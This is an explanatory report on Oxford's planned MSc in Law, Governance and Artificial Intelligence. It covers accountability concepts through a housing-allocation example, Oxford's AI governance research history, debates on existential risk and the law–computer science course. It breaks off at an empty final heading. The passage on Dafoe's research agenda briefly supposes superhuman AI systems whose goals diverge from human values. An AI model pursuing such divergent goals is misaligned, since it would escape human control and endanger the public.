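# Oxford's MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence

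## What Oxford announced in 2026

The MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence (the MSc) is a master's degree on how societies should govern artificial intelligence (AI). The University of Oxford announced it in early August 2026, and its Faculty of Law will run it together with the Department of Politics and International Relations (DPIR). Students will attend full-time and in person for 12 months, and Oxford expects the first cohort in the 2027–28 academic year. Teaching has not begun, so everything Oxford has published about the degree describes a plan.

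In England, a taught master's degree normally follows a bachelor's degree and takes one year full-time. Students attend lectures and seminars and earn the degree through exams, essays and often a dissertation or project, whereas doctoral students spend three years or more on one piece of original research. MSc stands for Master of Science, but Oxford also awards the degree in the social sciences.

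Public law is the branch of the Faculty of Law's work closest to the new degree. It covers what public bodies may do and how people can challenge them. DPIR's work covers comparative government (how the institutions of different states work), international relations and political theory, which Oxford lists as the three "pillars" of another of the department's degrees, the *MSc in Politics of Global Challenges*. Each department supplies one director. Rebecca Williams, Professor of Public Law and Criminal Law, works on the use of algorithms in decision-making. Ben Ansell, Professor of Comparative Democratic Institutions, has written on education, housing, inequality and democracy.

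The two departments publicly sought opinions on the degree before they announced it. By November 2025 at the latest, DPIR was inviting professionals, academics, students and employers to fill in a five-minute survey, and the Faculty of Law published a matching notice. They had not settled on a name. *The Faculty of Law needs your opinions on a new MSc* used "Law, Politics, and AI". DPIR's notice was titled *Help shape a new MSc in Politics, Law and AI*, but its text used "Law, Governance, and AI". The final title included "Governance" and left out "Politics".

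By 5 August 2026 the Faculty of Law had a course page online, *MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence*, and the faculty and DPIR each published an announcement. The faculty's announcement, *Faculty of Law and DPIR launch new MSc*, addressed graduates and professionals who want to understand what AI is doing to law, public institutions and regulation. DPIR's, *DPIR and Faculty of Law launch new MSc*, was aimed more directly at future policymakers and regulators. It gave growing demand for such people as a reason for the degree, but included no figures. Ansell's statement is nearly the same in both, but DPIR's version adds a sentence calling the questions AI raises "fundamentally questions of governance". By 10 September the faculty had added the fees to the course page: £34,850 for UK students and £52,630 for overseas students.

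The university publicised the degree on 14 October 2026, in *New Oxford MSc tackles the challenges of governing AI* (2026). According to its summary, some of the most difficult questions about AI are "not technological ones, but about accountability, public benefit and legal responsibility". In August the departments had listed five difficult questions, including fairness and democratic oversight. The shorter list still largely covers these two, because asking which members of the public benefit is a question about fairness, and democratic oversight is a form of accountability in which elected representatives or voters do the questioning. On the course page, the faculty uses both "public value" and "public benefit" without defining either, and the two phrases appear to mean the same thing.

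### What AI governance covers

AI governance means the laws, institutions, policies and norms by which people make and enforce decisions about building and using AI. This wording is close to a definition that the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave while at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019), Dafoe first described governance as the processes by which people make decisions and carry them out, then asked what makes those processes good. Dafoe said good governance is usually effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. Separating what governance is from whether it is good helps because a country can have a lot of AI governance and still do it badly.

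Other writers define AI governance differently. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes AI regulation, the formal rules set by governments and regulators, from AI governance, the wider set of practices by which organisations manage their own AI, including risk management, ethics committees and consultation with the people affected. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) follows a United Nations report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in using a much broader definition, which covers any initiative that addresses the risks of AI or tries to harness its potential. This definition is so broad that it includes an office training day on AI, which makes the term hard to use.

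Dafoe's version suits the MSc best, because a degree that joins law to politics has to cover statutes and regulators as well as what happens inside organisations where the law doesn't tell them what to do. For example, a town council might decide that an official must check every low score its software produces. Even if no law requires that check, it may matter more to the people with low scores than anything Parliament has passed.

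### A family refused a home

People often don't clearly distinguish accountability, public benefit and legal responsibility in ordinary speech. Farrar (2026) uses "accountable" in the title and "legal responsibility" in the summary of *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, a *Harvard Magazine* article on autonomous AI agents, for what seems to be the same question. The three concepts are easier to tell apart in a specific case.

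Suppose an English council has many more applicants for social housing than homes to let. The law requires councils to have a scheme for deciding who comes first. This council buys an AI system that reads applications and supporting letters, scores each household's need and ranks the households. When a family with a disabled child applies, the system misreads a hospital letter and scores them too low. The council relies on the score and refuses the family a flat, which goes to a household in less need.

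Someone now has to explain the refusal. This is a matter of accountability, the duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. The idea in this form comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, whose 2007 definition is widely used in writing on AI, according to *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024). Bovens describes a relation between an "actor", whose conduct is in question, and a "forum", which may be a court, a supervisor, an auditor or the general public.

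*Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) divides the relation into steps that closely fit the family's case. The actor first informs the forum about what it did, so the council hands over the score, the hospital letter and the rule it applied. The forum can then question the information or the conduct itself. Here the forum might be the ombudsman who investigates complaints about English councils, and an obvious question is why the letter didn't change the score. Next the forum passes judgement. Finally, the actor must face possible consequences, such as public criticism or an order to decide the case again.

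*LAAF* (2026) is a proposal for accountability in applications of large language models, which are AI systems trained on text so that they can read, classify and write it. It adds another element of accountability, the standards by which the forum judges the actor. Under its definition, accountability requires all five elements: an actor, a forum, standards, a process for explaining, and consequences. A council could publish its housing rules and open its files to the ombudsman but still fail this test if nobody had specified how accurately the software must read a medical letter.

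The European Union has a looser definition. In its Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a checklist for organisations that build or use AI, an accountable person is responsible for their actions and "must be able to explain their aims, motivations, and reasons". *What Does AI Success Look Like?* adopts this definition, which mentions no forum, so a council could meet it without giving its explanation to anyone. *LAAF* prefers Bovens's definition because it requires specifying to whom someone is accountable. That preference seems right for the refused family, since an explanation they cannot demand is of little use to them. The disagreement partly reflects a distinction Bovens drew in 2010 between accountability as a virtue, a quality one hopes to find in an official, and accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that works whether or not the official is virtuous.

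Even those who want a mechanism disagree about timing. *Designing Accountable Systems* contrasts Bovens, who expects the actor to keep the forum regularly informed, with Lindberg, another theorist of accountability, who requires only that the forum can demand an account at any time. Lindberg's arrangement depends on somebody complaining. Families who never learn that software scored them are unlikely to complain about the score, so a council that waits for complaints may not find out about the misread letters for years. Regular reports on errors would reveal them sooner but would take some staff time.

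A harder problem is that the council may not know the answer. It bought the system, so its housing officer may understand the score no better than the family does. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) discusses a similar case, in which an employee of a public body loses a promotion and the personnel department tries to explain what the algorithm did. It argues that if people can demand an answer from the public body but not from the developer, they have answerability in form only. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) address the same point from the legal side. In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, they find a sense of "answerability", a need to give an account, at the core of every theory of accountability they review. The council can partly solve the problem when it buys the system, by writing into the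 contract that the supplier must explain individual scores on request. After the refusal, it cannot add that requirement unless the supplier agrees.

### Who gains, and who pays

Whether the council should use the system at all is a separate question. It depends on public benefit, meaning whether a use of AI leaves the public better off, counting who gains and who loses. A ranking system doesn't add to the supply of homes, so when it misplaces one family, another household gains the home that family loses. Any benefit to the public has to come from better matching of homes to need, quicker decisions, or staff time freed for other work.

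An average error rate can hide harm to a smaller group, as an invented example shows. Suppose the council's staff used to misjudge 50 of every 1,000 applicants, and the AI system misjudges 30. The overall error rate has fallen from 5% to 3%. Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants send medical letters written in a language other than English. The staff misjudged 5 of those 100, the same rate as for everyone else. The system misjudges 20 of them and 10 of the other 900, so the error rate has risen from 5% to 20% for the smaller group and fallen from 5% to about 1% for everyone else. Whether the council should accept that exchange is a political question as much as a statistical one, and people can only ask it if somebody has counted the errors for each group.

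Public benefit and accountability can also conflict. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* describes a hypothetical company whose software departs from the public body's specification in ways the public body does not understand, but produces better results for the community than following it would have. The officials who are supposed to answer for the decisions then cannot do so. A council in that position might reasonably keep the software while it presses for an explanation, but it could not claim in the meantime to be accountable for the rankings in Bovens's sense.

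The refused family has spent another year in a flat that does not suit the child, perhaps at a higher rent. Who pays for that depends on who is legally responsible, meaning whom the law holds to account for a harm through compensation or punishment. This could be the council, which made the decision, or the supplier, which made the software, but it is quite possible that neither will pay. An English court that finds a council's decision unlawful will usually cancel it and have the council decide again. To claim money, the family would need a further ground, such as negligence. The council may recover its own losses under its contract with the supplier, but the family has no such contract. If a regulator fined the council for mishandling the family's data, the money would go to the state.

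So the council could be fully accountable, explaining the error, accepting the ombudsman's criticism and reversing the refusal, and the family would still be out of pocket for the year. The family could also get its money without learning what went wrong, if an insurer settles the claim on condition that nobody admits fault. Accountability can include payment, since a court can order damages as a consequence after hearing the council's account. Some writers treat responsibility as part of accountability for similar reasons. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* does so because it treats responsibility as a set of obligations fixed in advance. But the difference between accountability and payment still matters in practice to a family deciding whether to complain to an ombudsman or sue.

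The case mostly supports the university's October claim. If the supplier corrects the fault, the next family with a hospital letter will get a proper score, but improving the software will not settle what the council owes the first family, or how many errors in one group to accept in exchange for fewer in another. Still, the claim separates technological questions from the rest a little too sharply. To explain the refusal, an officer has to find out how the system treated the letter, which is technical work. Williams put it better in August, saying that AI governance "cannot be understood through law, technology or politics alone", and the planned degree accordingly teaches some computing alongside the law and politics.

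## Research on AI governance at Oxford before the degree, 2005–2026

Researchers at Oxford were working on AI governance long before the university planned a degree in it. Some worried mainly about what much more powerful AI might do to humanity, while others studied what existing systems were already doing to people.

Oxford's work on future AI began at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. The institute was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, and its researchers studied threats to human survival. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an AI far more capable than humans might be very hard to control.

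Controlling such a system is partly a political problem, because somebody has to decide who builds it, how fast and under what rules. Dafoe took up the political side. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says he founded it in 2018. It succeeded an Oxford programme that began in 2017 and a group based at Yale.

GovAI was small, with five full-time researchers in 2018 and nine in 2020, according to its annual reports. Its largest supporter was Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, which around 2018 awarded £13.3 million to the Future of Humanity Institute as a whole. Among GovAI's researchers, Jeffrey Ding wrote a report on China's AI strategy that dozens of news outlets cited, and Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about AI. In 2020 the group proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share a substantial part of their profits if AI ever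 gave them an extremely large part of the world economy.

### Dafoe's research agenda

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) set out what the new field should study. He defined its problem as "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" to make the development and use of advanced AI as beneficial as possible. By advanced AI he meant systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. This definition is narrower than his 2019 one and largely excludes systems such as a council's housing software.

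To explain the urgency, Dafoe imagined a leading AI laboratory realising a year later that a big 6-to-24-month push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or AI research. He wanted governments, companies and the public to work out what to do beforehand.

Dafoe named four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Rulers could use surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons to make a dictatorship very hard to overthrow. A sudden military advantage could tempt a great power into war. Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals don't fully match human values. Competition could keep forcing countries and companies to give up what they care about to stay powerful. He described all four as negative externalities, the economists' term for harms to people other than those who cause them. For example, a company that releases an unsafe system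 too early collects the profit, while most of the danger falls on everyone else, including people not yet born.

Dafoe divided the research into three clusters, which he compared to the work of building a new city. One cluster, the "technical landscape", covers what future AI systems could do, how quickly progress will come and what it takes to make the systems safe. It corresponds to the builders' need to know the price and strength of steel. Dafoe wanted researchers to measure inputs such as computing power, data and talent, and to test whether these predict progress. He also asked which new abilities would help attackers more than defenders.

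"AI politics" is the study of conflicts over AI between groups that want different things, as a city's developers, residents and businesses do. On politics within countries, Dafoe asked whether AI would strengthen authoritarian governments, how states would respond to large rises in unemployment, and what would stir up public opinion. On politics between countries, he asked when a state would take control of AI research, what could start an international race, and how countries might get out of one.

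"Ideal governance" corresponds to the city's master plan. It covers the values a worldwide system should serve and the institutions that could put them into practice. Dafoe also included the practical question of how to assure powerful countries and companies that the plan is compatible with their interests.

### What safety costs

The technical cluster includes the question of how much extra it costs to make an advanced AI system safe, which has large political consequences. Dafoe distinguished three views. On the easy view, preventing catastrophe costs perhaps 1–10% as much as developing the system. On the medium view it costs 10–100%, and on the hard view more than 100%.

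Suppose two companies each need ten months to build a system, and safety work adds a percentage to that time. An extra 5% delays the launch by half a month, 50% by five months, and 150% by fifteen. Whether a company will accept a five-month delay depends on what it loses by launching second. It loses little if customers are happy to wait, but if the first to launch takes nearly the whole market, a careful company loses that market to a careless rival. Both companies may then skip the safety work, even if both would prefer that neither did.

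A shared rule could solve this if the companies can agree on what counts as safe and each can check that the others have complied. Dafoe concluded that the world could probably manage without radical new institutions if safety requires little sacrifice and a small lead brings little advantage. If either condition fails, governing AI becomes much harder. He did not settle on how much sacrifice safety requires, and he included "We don't know" in his list of views. Some people who hold the medium view expect a few accidents to bring lawsuits and regulation that correct the companies' incentives. Dafoe pointed out that this assumes recoverable accidents will happen before an unrecoverable one.

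### The group leaves and the institute closes

Dafoe's group left the university in 2021. DeepMind, Google's AI company, had offered him a senior role, and Oxford said he could not hold both posts. GovAI announced its relaunch as an independent non-profit on 28 October 2021. Garfinkel wrote in a review of that year that he had become acting director and Dafoe president. The group moved from Oxford to London in June 2025.

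The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which it said had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The university told the press only that it had decided to close the institute after considering how best to organise its research.

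Some Oxford researchers still work on the dangers of advanced AI. In May 2024, about five weeks after the closure, the University of Oxford (2024) publicised "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper in *Science* whose authors included Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann of Oxford. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) called for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

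### Research on present harms

The Oxford Internet Institute, a university department founded in 2001, studies how digital technology affects society. Much of its AI research concerns products that people already use. Mark Graham and colleagues found that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Moltbook’s new society*. Other researchers there worked with the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany on AI tools that write or edit social media posts. Their main result was that the tools can introduce hidden biases that spread through online networks, according to press reports collected in the Oxford Internet Institute's *How much is AI hacking your emotions?* The researchers think many slight changes to posts, each with little effect alone, could shift public opinion over time.

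The Institute for Ethics in AI is part of the Faculty of Philosophy, as the Future of Humanity Institute was. Oxford announced it in June 2019, after a donation from the American financier Stephen Schwarzman, and launched it in February 2021. In *Time is running out* (The Sunday Times, 2023), members of the institute listed concerns including job losses, weapons that could violate the laws of war and, more generally, AI replacing everyday contact between people. In 2025 the institute's *AI Ethics at Oxford Blog* carried articles on chatbots, care robots and why harm done by AI escapes accountability.

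From 2019, the Faculty of Law's own research group worked with computer scientists on the uses of AI in English legal practice. Lawyers tend to start from an existing right or duty, such as the right to challenge an official decision, and ask whether it still works when software has helped make the decision.

People moved between these groups and Dafoe's. Carina Prunkl, a member of the ethics institute and an affiliate of GovAI, wrote a paper with Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge on how far concern about near-term risks conflicts with concern about long-term ones. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring researchers to describe the possible effects of their work on society. A guide to the requirement, written by members of the two groups, drew more than 14,000 views.

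### The dispute over existential risk

Some researchers at Oxford doubted that concern about existential risk, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's future, fitted so easily with concern about AI's present harms. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had just warned about the technology, and an open letter had called for a pause in its development. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), both at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded in *No need to wait for the future* that imagined catastrophes were drawing attention away from "real ethical dangers posed now by AI". Their examples were recruitment software that favours men for computing jobs because it has learned that most computer experts are men, false but convincing answers from chatbots, and the water and energy that AI consumes.

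Wachter and Mittelstadt also wrote that AI was not on a path to surpassing human intelligence. That claim is much less convincing now that AI has become so much more capable. Their point about attention does not depend on it, but it does need evidence that worry about catastrophe takes money or political effort away from present problems, and they offered none. The effect is plausible, since a minister has limited time and a company may find it more comfortable to discuss extinction than its biased software.

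By autumn 2026 some of the most prominent warnings about AI came from people in the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt", as Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI's existential crisis*, took up the companies' warnings on 20 October. They argued that because the public funds and fuels AI, it should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that say their own technology might be an existential risk. This is a better argument than the one from 2023, because it rests on public benefit and works whether or not the warnings are true. If they are true, the companies are exposing everyone to an enormous danger in return for a promise. If they are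 exaggerated, the public still bears the ordinary harms.

Replying from the long-term side, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales argues that present harms could interact and add up to an existential catastrophe. To invent an example, misinformation could make it harder for voters to agree on any regulation of AI, and weak regulation could then let other harms grow. Bales claims only that such an outcome is plausible enough to be worth examining. If Bales is right, work on bias and misinformation also reduces the risk of catastrophe, and the two sides have less to disagree about. But such work, for example on fairer recruitment software, would not help with a superhuman system that has the wrong goals, which was also on Dafoe's list.

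The two sides can see different problems in the same incident. Google's photo software once labelled Black people as gorillas, and the company responded by removing the gorilla category. Dafoe cited the removal in 2018 as the kind of patch that would not work for more powerful systems. Someone focused on present harms would say that the insult to the people in the photographs needs a remedy even if AI never becomes more powerful.

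They differ less over what governments should do. SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control* reports that the *Science* paper called for expert oversight bodies with far more money, noting that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million a year, against $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration. It also called for rigorous risk assessments with enforceable consequences, and a duty on companies to show that their systems cannot cause harm. Anyone worried about biased recruitment software could support all of this. The disagreement would return once an oversight body had to choose between testing software that thousands of employers already use and testing an unreleased system for dangerous abilities.

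### What Oxford already taught

Earlier Oxford degrees taught parts of the subject. The Oxford Internet Institute's *MSc in Social Science of the Internet* covers how the internet affects society, and its *MSc in Social Data Science* covers using large amounts of data to study human behaviour. A student could also write a doctoral thesis on AI governance. Jade Leung finished the first such thesis from Dafoe's group in 2019, on who ends up controlling powerful new technologies. That autumn, Prunkl organised a course on the ethics of AI, according to GovAI's annual report.

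On its pages, Oxford traces the MSc to teaching in the Faculty of Law, particularly a course that law and computer science students have taken together since 2019, rather than to Dafoe's group. The group's links with DPIR grew in 2019 and 2020, but it had been independent for four years when the two departments asked the public about a new degree.

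## The study and the trial course behind the degree, 2018–2026

The course for law and computer science students came out of a research project on English lawyers' use of technology. In 2018 the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funding body, awarded £1.2 million to the project, "Unlocking the Potential of AI for English Law". The University of Oxford said the project would involve its own lawyers, economists, computer scientists, education researchers and business school. John Armour of the Faculty of Law led the team. Its partners included the international law firms Slaughter and May and Allen & Overy, and the Law Society, which represents solicitors.

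The team set out to learn what was holding back the use of AI in legal services. It mainly asked what lawyers needed to learn about technology and programmers about law. It also studied the use of AI to settle disputes, and compared British training with training in countries such as the United States and Singapore. The team committed to turning its answers into courses that universities and firms could teach.

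Improving legal services is a different aim from the MSc's, though the two overlap a little. Williams and Janeček (2021) argued in *LawTech Education* that technology could benefit the public by lowering the price of legal work, giving more people and small businesses access to justice. But the project as Oxford announced it was about law firms and their clients, and its questions did not include how to govern AI.

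### What solicitors expected to need

Three members of the team, Mari Sako, Armour and Richard Parnham, surveyed solicitors, the lawyers who advise clients and do most of the everyday legal work in England and Wales. They sent questionnaires to 10,000 solicitors chosen at random. They received 353 completed responses, or about 3.5%, according to Legal Futures' *Don't believe the hype*. The survey ran from November 2019 to January 2020, according to the Law Gazette.

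*Education for the Provision of Technologically Enhanced Legal Services* (Janeček, Williams and Keep, 2021) reports that fewer than a quarter of respondents had used AI-based legal software, but 90% expected to need some training in AI and digital technology within three years. They most often named data analytics, the use of software to find patterns in large amounts of information (71%), followed by the legal issues raised by AI (65%). The ethical issues were named by 48%.

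Few had already received such training. In the previous three years, 38% had spent at least a day learning specific software that their employer had adopted, but only 12% had spent a day on the legal issues raised by AI.

The researchers did not claim that their sample was representative. Solicitors interested in technology were probably more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, so the use of AI among all solicitors may have been even lower. The 90% who said they would need training may be too high a figure for the same reason, and also because respondents could say so without committing to any training. Half of the respondents ranked an outside provider as their first choice for training, which was encouraging for a university but doesn't show how many would have paid.

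Solicitors who had received training were more likely to expect to need more. The researchers warned of a "self-reinforcing division" between trained and untrained solicitors. A likely explanation is that people have to know a little about data analytics to notice that they are bad at it. If so, surveying people about their needs will miss some of the needs of those who know least.

### Five things lawyers need to learn

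To get more detail, the team interviewed 19 people in 16 sessions in 2019 and 2020, each lasting 45 to 90 minutes. The interviewees came from nine large or medium-sized law firms, three legal technology companies, a barristers' organisation, a legal publisher and a law library. From the interviews, Janeček, Williams and Keep identified five learning needs for lawyers who want to use technology to improve their services.

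Janeček and colleagues began with mindset, the need for lawyers and computer scientists to understand how the other profession thinks. When lawyers say "You can't do this", they usually mean that the law forbids it. Computer scientists who use the same words mean that it is impossible unless somebody shows them a way. A programmer may therefore take a lawyer's warning as a technical challenge and look for a way round it. Computer scientists judge a program by whether it works, whereas lawyers expect good advice to consider every argument and risk, and they value a fair procedure even when it is slow. Janeček and colleagues exaggerate this contrast when they call procedural justice irrelevant to computer science. Many computer scientists study whether software treats people fairly, and one of them helped to teach algorithmic discrimination on the Oxford course.

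Lawyers also need to see their own documents as data. Law firms produce huge numbers of e-mails, drafts and memos, and often leave them in a folder labelled "other". Suppose a firm wants to know how often it has agreed to limit a client's liability. If its contracts call that client "Brown Ltd", "Browns" and "the Supplier", simple software will count three clients. A firm that names people and companies consistently from the start can answer such questions much more easily.

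"Agile systems and design thinking" is the authors' rather clumsy name for turning a vague problem into one a computer can solve, then improving the solution by trial and error. For example, a programmer can do little with "Is this lease risky?" but can start on "Find every clause that lets the landlord end the lease with less than three months' notice." The first version will miss some clauses, so the team has to check which ones and try again. An interviewee at a City of London firm wondered how experienced lawyers would cope with this, since they aren't used to getting things wrong.

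The fourth need, commercial awareness, is knowing what clients will pay for and what the firm can afford to build. One interviewee said that instead of asking for technology, clients ask, "How are you going to demonstrate you've done it cheaper?" A lawyer with commercial awareness will release a good tool that the team can finish rather than pursue a perfect one that it can't.

The last item on the list, digital ethics and the law of AI, is the closest to the MSc. It includes a discussion of systems trained on past legal decisions. Such a system can reveal that some of those decisions were biased, and a firm that uses it without noticing this may repeat the bias in its advice. Making the system better at predicting what judges will decide doesn't help, because it will also predict the biased decisions more accurately.

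The authors called someone who has mastered all five areas a "Legal Technologist", a title that several interviewees had used. The Law Society of Scotland was already accrediting people under that name. A firm could also spread the skills across a team. The authors expected ordinary lawyers to need some of them, if only to recognise problems that a computer might help solve.

The list has a large gap as a basis for the MSc, because none of the organisations was a regulator, a government department or a small high-street firm. The authors also limited the article to AI's effects on how lawyers work and set aside the new questions that AI raises for the law itself. An official who buys software to rank housing applicants could use some of the same knowledge, for example to question the supplier about errors. But the list comes from people who sell legal services or supply those who do, and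 an official might have ranked commercial awareness much lower and the public's right to an explanation much higher.

### Whether lawyers must code

Most of the interviewees talked about programming and agreed that lawyers don't have to learn it. One said lawyers "just need to understand how it works, not necessarily how to do it".

Janeček and colleagues gave a more complicated answer, because they thought "coding" could mean several things. A lawyer who highlights passages of a client's letter in different colours and writes comments in the margin is already coding in one sense, because the marks break the client's story into the parts of a legal problem. Software developers do something similar before they write instructions for the computer. Janeček and colleagues concluded that lawyers who want help from computers need to code legal issues in this sense, but don't necessarily need much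 skill in a programming language.

The distinction is useful for deciding what to teach, although this meaning of "code" is much broader than the one most people have in mind when they ask whether lawyers should learn to code. Law students can practise breaking a rule into steps without writing a program, and they may discover that some rules can't be broken down this way. The authors doubted that anyone could automate ideas such as reasonableness or fairness, which are open to many interpretations. They wanted lawyers to learn technology on top of a detailed knowledge of the law, though they accepted that some traditional skills, such as drafting contracts, might matter less.

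Williams still held this view in *Creating 'bilingual' thinkers*, which the Oxford Faculty of Law had published by December 2025. She said Oxford would not teach law students or legal professionals to code. The aim was for them to have productive conversations with computer scientists.

### How far lawyers' use of AI has moved

The interviews took place before most lawyers had heard of large language models. An interviewee from a medium-sized law firm said that until the profession adopted AI broadly, it would be hard to know whether there was a training gap.

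LexisNexis, which sells legal information and AI tools to lawyers, surveyed 543 UK legal professionals in mid-2026 and found that 94% used AI for legal work, up from 61% a year earlier and 11% in 2023 (Hilborne, 2026, *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors*). About a third used it every day, and one in ten said they depended on it to do their jobs. The 11% is lower than the Oxford figure from three years before because LexisNexis has been tracking generative AI, which writes text (*Scaling up*), while the Oxford team asked about any legal software that used AI.

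LexisNexis sells AI to lawyers, so it has an interest in reporting that they use it. Clio, another legal software company, found a similar 89% among more than 500 professionals in the UK and Ireland, the Law Gazette reported. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, found that only 12% of small firms had tried generative AI, according to New Law Journal's *NLJ this week* (2025). The regulator's *Sole Practitioners' and Small Firms' Use of Technology and Innovation* covered firms with at most four partners and £400,000 in annual turnover, and came out a year before the LexisNexis survey. It seems safe to say that most lawyers now use AI, and that the smallest firms were well behind in 2025.

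Lawyers have become more worried about AI as they use it more. In the LexisNexis surveys, the share concerned about inaccurate or invented information rose from 57% at the beginning of 2024 to 83% in 2026. They have good reason. According to the Law Gazette, the Solicitors Regulation Authority received 42 reports of possible AI misuse by solicitors between July 2025 and July 2026, and was investigating inaccurate citations among other problems. On 17 August 2026 it issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI*, to every firm and individual it regulates.

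These changes make the five needs look incomplete. Janeček and colleagues were mostly thinking of lawyers who would help to build technology. Today a typical lawyer types a question into a finished product, and the most important skill is checking whether the answer is true. Janeček and colleagues do say that lawyers should understand what a technology can and cannot do, and they hold the whole firm responsible for checking its systems, but they don't list checking as a separate need.

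Some of the old findings have held up better. One interviewee said of AI that "it's quite hard sometimes to make money out of it". In 2026 the accountancy firm PwC found that almost two-thirds of the UK's top 100 law firms had implemented AI but fewer than one in ten reported financial benefits, according to Law360's *UK Law Firms See AI Gains But Few Turn Them Into Profit*.

### The Law and Computer Science course

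While the interviews were going on, the team tried out its ideas on students. Williams and Tom Melham, a professor of computer science, opened the Law and Computer Science course on 15 October 2019, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Oxford Brings Together Experts and Students from Law and Computer Science*. It was an option for students taking a master's degree in either subject or the fourth year of an undergraduate degree in computer science.

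The Oxford Department of Computer Science published the syllabus on its 2019–20 course page, *Law and Computer Science*. In a typical two-hour session, a lawyer and then a computer scientist spoke for half an hour each, and students spent the second hour in discussion. The early sessions introduced each discipline to students of the other. Later ones covered technology in legal practice, such as automated ways of settling disputes, and then areas of law that technology was changing, such as criminal evidence and employment. Wachter, from the Oxford Internet Institute, helped teach a session on fairness and inequality.

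Only one of the sixteen sessions was specifically about public law and decisions by algorithm, the subject of the refused family's case. Williams taught it with the computer scientist Reuben Binns. Students would therefore have learned much more about law firms than about how governments use AI.

Each student also joined a team of three lawyers and three computer scientists to build a working prototype of a legal product. In the first year every team used a blockchain, a shared record held on many computers so that no one can secretly change it. They wrote "smart contracts", programs on the blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. The four projects dealt with shareholder voting, event tickets, the EU's carbon emissions trading scheme and a local network for trading green energy, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Law and Computer Science* (2020). On 12 March 2020 the teams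 presented them online as mock investment pitches to an audience that included law firms and the government agency Innovate UK.

From the second year, teams could choose natural language processing (software that works with ordinary text) instead. Lawyers and other professionals also began to mentor the teams throughout the course. In the first year, outsiders had seen only the final presentations. In 2021, one team built an app for venues to record visitors during the pandemic, according to the Oxford Department of Computer Science's *Law and Computer Science* (2021). Another built a tool to score the risk in standard contract clauses.

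The course has grown since then. The Oxford Department of Computer Science's *Law and Computer Science* page for 2026–27 shows the same basic design as in the trial year, with these differences in scale and assessment:

| | 2019–20 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Students from each side | 12 | Up to 20 |
| Teams | Four teams of six | Up to five teams of eight |
| Taught sessions | Sixteen, two hours each | Sixteen, two hours each |
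| Time on the practical project | 20–30 hours, 10 of them with staff | About 25 hours, plus scheduled sessions |
| Basis of the project grade | Group presentation, group report and one-page individual report | Group presentation only |
| Exam | Two 3,000-word essays | Two 3,000-word essays |
| Tutorials for law students | 8 hours | 4 hours |

The course can now take 40 students, up from 24, but law students get half as much tutorial time. Dropping the individual report also makes it harder for staff to tell who did what in a team of eight. The essays do test each student separately, and everyone answers the same paper. Computer science students get two and a half hours of classes on essay writing, which many of them will not have done for years.

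### One project and the limit of five teams

*Education at the Interface*, from the Oxford Department of Computer Science, briefly describes an e-mail plug-in that one team designed to catch requests to delete personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, people can ask an organisation to erase the data it holds about them, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. They don't have to use legal terms. "Please get rid of everything you have on me", at the bottom of a complaint about a late parcel, could be a valid request, and a busy employee could easily miss it.

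The plug-in would detect such requests and estimate how urgent each one was. The team wanted the software to improve as organisations around the world used it, but this raised a privacy problem because it would learn from private e-mails. To address this, they proposed secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data.

A project like this needs both law and computer science students. The lawyers have to decide what counts as a request and when the organisation may refuse, and the computer scientists have to make software that recognises requests. They have to decide together how readily the software should flag e-mails, because staff will start to ignore it if it flags too many and the organisation will break the law if it flags too few.

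The Department of Computer Science caps the course at 20 students from each side because the practical exercise "doesn't scale well" beyond five groups. The department doesn't say why, but the timetable that Williams and Janeček published in 2021 suggests an explanation. It had six formal project sessions, in which teams pitched an idea, reported progress, received feedback, rehearsed and gave a final presentation. If each team needs 20 minutes for a presentation and questions, five teams take an hour and 40 minutes, and ten take more than three hours. A mentor with twice as many teams would also have half as much time for each.

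Larger teams are another way to fit more students in, and Oxford has already moved from six to eight. But a team of eight contains 28 pairs of people who may need to agree on something, compared with 15 in a team of six. The course must also take equal numbers of law students and computer scientists, so if 60 law students and only 20 computer scientists wanted places, it could take only 40 people. The MSc will face some of the same difficulties, since its students are also to do a group project, the Capstone Project.

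### Whether the course works

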